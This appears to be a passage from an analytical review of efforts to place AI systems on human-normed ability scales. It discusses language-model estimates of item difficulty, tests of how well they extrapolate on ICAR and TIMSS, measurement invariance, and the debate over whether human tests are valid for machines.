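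If the estimates are accurate, evaluators could place new benchmarks on the scale without testing anyone. A language model would use written rubrics to rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, and the calibration would convert those ratings into shares of the world's population.

Romero and colleagues found that the conversion differs greatly between abilities. Moving a question up two levels on the volume rubric, which reflects how long a task takes, cut the estimated success rate about a thousandfold. On the spatial reasoning rubric, it cut the rate by only about 37%. A "level 4" rating can therefore be much rarer for one ability than for another, so comparing a system's strengths without the conversion would be misleading.

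### Testing the extrapolation

The estimates for the world can't be checked directly, so Romero and colleagues gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as women or students in one country, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test, which the researchers knew. The tests included ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, and TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren in mathematics and science. The table also shows the results of using the subgroup's rate unchanged.

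| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, language models | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Average error, subgroup's rate unchanged | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Correlation with the true rates, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with the true rates, subgroup's rate unchanged | 0.95 | 0.83 |

An error of 0.03 is 3 percentage points. On ICAR, the models cut the average error by roughly 40% to 55%. On TIMSS, it would have been better to leave the rates unchanged. The best two models barely reduced the error, the other three increased it, and all five ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the subgroup's own results did. The correlations are not perfectly comparable, because the unchanged-rate figures are averages over separate groups, but the gap on TIMSS is large.

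These checks were also much easier than the real task, because the subgroup was part of the total that the models had to estimate. Women made up 66% of the original ICAR sample, so if 60% of them solved a question, the overall rate had to be between 40% and 74%, however many men solved it. To estimate results for the world population from PISA, a model has to extrapolate from 15-year-olds in school to people of every age. EFPA rates norms as inadequate if a publisher extends a statistical model beyond the ages covered by its data.

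The models gave very different estimates of the share of the world's population that could answer each question. On PISA questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the students' actual success rates by 13 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1's differed by 33. Either set of estimates could be right, since the world's population should differ from the students. But the two sets must have been at least 20 points apart on average. If one model estimates that 30% of the world can answer a question and another estimates 10%, the question's level is 0.52 by the first estimate and 1 by the second.

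The method also worked unevenly across countries. Romero and colleagues sorted the TIMSS countries into two clusters. The correlation was about 0.59 in the cluster that included the United States, England and Australia, and about 0.02 in the one that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. They present this as a useful measure of cultural distance from the models' training data. But it is a serious fault in a scale that is supposed to represent the whole world, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries where the method did best.

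Other research suggests that language models underestimate how hard questions are for people. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that ten models did so on a Brazilian achievement test with 1,031 questions. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT 5.4 on a reading and writing test. Romero and colleagues give their models a real success rate to start from, which should reduce this bias. If the bias remains, the models overestimate how many people can answer the questions, so an AI system that solves them would seem less exceptional than it is.

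The scale is least certain at the top. An error of 4 percentage points hardly matters for a question that half the world can answer, but it could make a question that 1% can answer look like one that 5% can, lowering its level from 2 to 1.3. At level 5, success rates are thousands of times smaller than the average error on ICAR. The scale is therefore better suited to placing a system near or below typical people than to measuring how far it exceeds them.

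Romero and colleagues respond to concerns about their choice of population by arguing that human data only set the units, much as a survey of the Earth once set the length of the metre. Specific groups, such as educated adults, can still be placed on the scale afterwards. This is a good answer for someone who only wants to compare two systems, since a wrong unit affects both equally. But a statement such as "one person in 100 could do this" is still wrong if the estimate of people's performance is wrong.

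### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Even with good norms, a human test may not be valid for an AI system. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving an AI system such a test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose and calibrate test questions by studying how people answer them, and a language model doesn't belong to that population.

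The technical term for what might be missing is measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same underlying ability have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. Suppose an arithmetic test contains long stories in English. A recent immigrant may score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at arithmetic, so the test isn't invariant between their groups, and part of the difference in their scores comes from their skill in English.

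Psychologists often check this by fitting a line for each question or scale:

score = α + λ × ability + noise

Suppose α is 10 and λ is 0.8 for people, so that a score of 70 indicates an ability of 75. If an AI system has seen similar questions in training, its α might be 40, and with the same λ, the same score would indicate an ability of 37.5. The system's percentile would correctly rank its score among people's scores but greatly overstate its ability.

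The clearest evidence of failure comes from personality tests. Many contain pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and reverse the score for one of them. A language model that answers 4 out of 5 to both gets a 4 and a 2, which average to 3. Human averages on one such test range from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks ordinary even though its answers contradict each other. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three models tended to agree with statements in this way, and their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in people's answers. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality. According to Sühr and colleagues, it found that the models' scores didn't correspond to how they behaved in actual tasks.

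Tests of ability have right answers, so a model can't do well just by agreeing with everything. But different questions are hard for people and for AI systems. In *RIDE* (2025), human ratings of the difficulty of mathematics problems correlated with AI models' accuracy at only about −0.5.

This can make a tie meaningless. Suppose people answer 95% of counting questions and 45% of chemistry questions correctly, and an AI system answers 50% and 90%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 70%. If 80% of the questions were about chemistry, people would score 55% and the system 82%. The mix of questions has less effect on which of two people scores higher, because someone who is good at chemistry can almost always count.

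### Replies to the objection

Burnell and colleagues answer that they measure what a system can accomplish and take no position on how it does so. That is enough to defend a claim such as "the system outscored 88% of adults on these questions", which is true or false however the system works, but not "the system reasons better than 88% of adults", which readers will take as a prediction about other tasks. Burnell and colleagues partly accept this. They want several kinds of task for each faculty, list construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is meant to) among the sources of uncertainty, and say that researchers still have to show how the faculties relate to real work. Morris and colleagues similarly wanted researchers to check whether psychological tests suit machines before using them.

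Romero and colleagues reply that people's and AI systems' errors are correlated when difficulty is measured well, and that AI success falls along a smooth curve as difficulty rises. The correlation in *RIDE* supports the first, weaker claim, because how hard a problem is for people helps predict how hard it is for AI. But with a correlation of that size, a system could still solve many problems that few people can solve and fail many that most people can.

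Sühr and colleagues would rather develop tests specifically for AI. These could better predict how one model will differ from another, but their norms would have to come from AI systems. Romero and colleagues object that this population changes too quickly to be a stable reference. An average model of 2024 would be very weak by the standards of late 2026. Test publishers argue over whether to renew their norms after eight years or 25, whereas norms for AI might last only months. Employers also couldn't tell from a score relative to other models whether a system does a job better than their staff.

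An employer choosing between a person and an AI system can compare the two on the job itself. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising experiment, the AI system raised more than the canvassers did, and the extra money was useful to the charity whether or not persuasion is the same ability in people and machines. Measurement invariance would matter if the charity took that result as evidence that the system could also train its canvassers or negotiate with its landlord.
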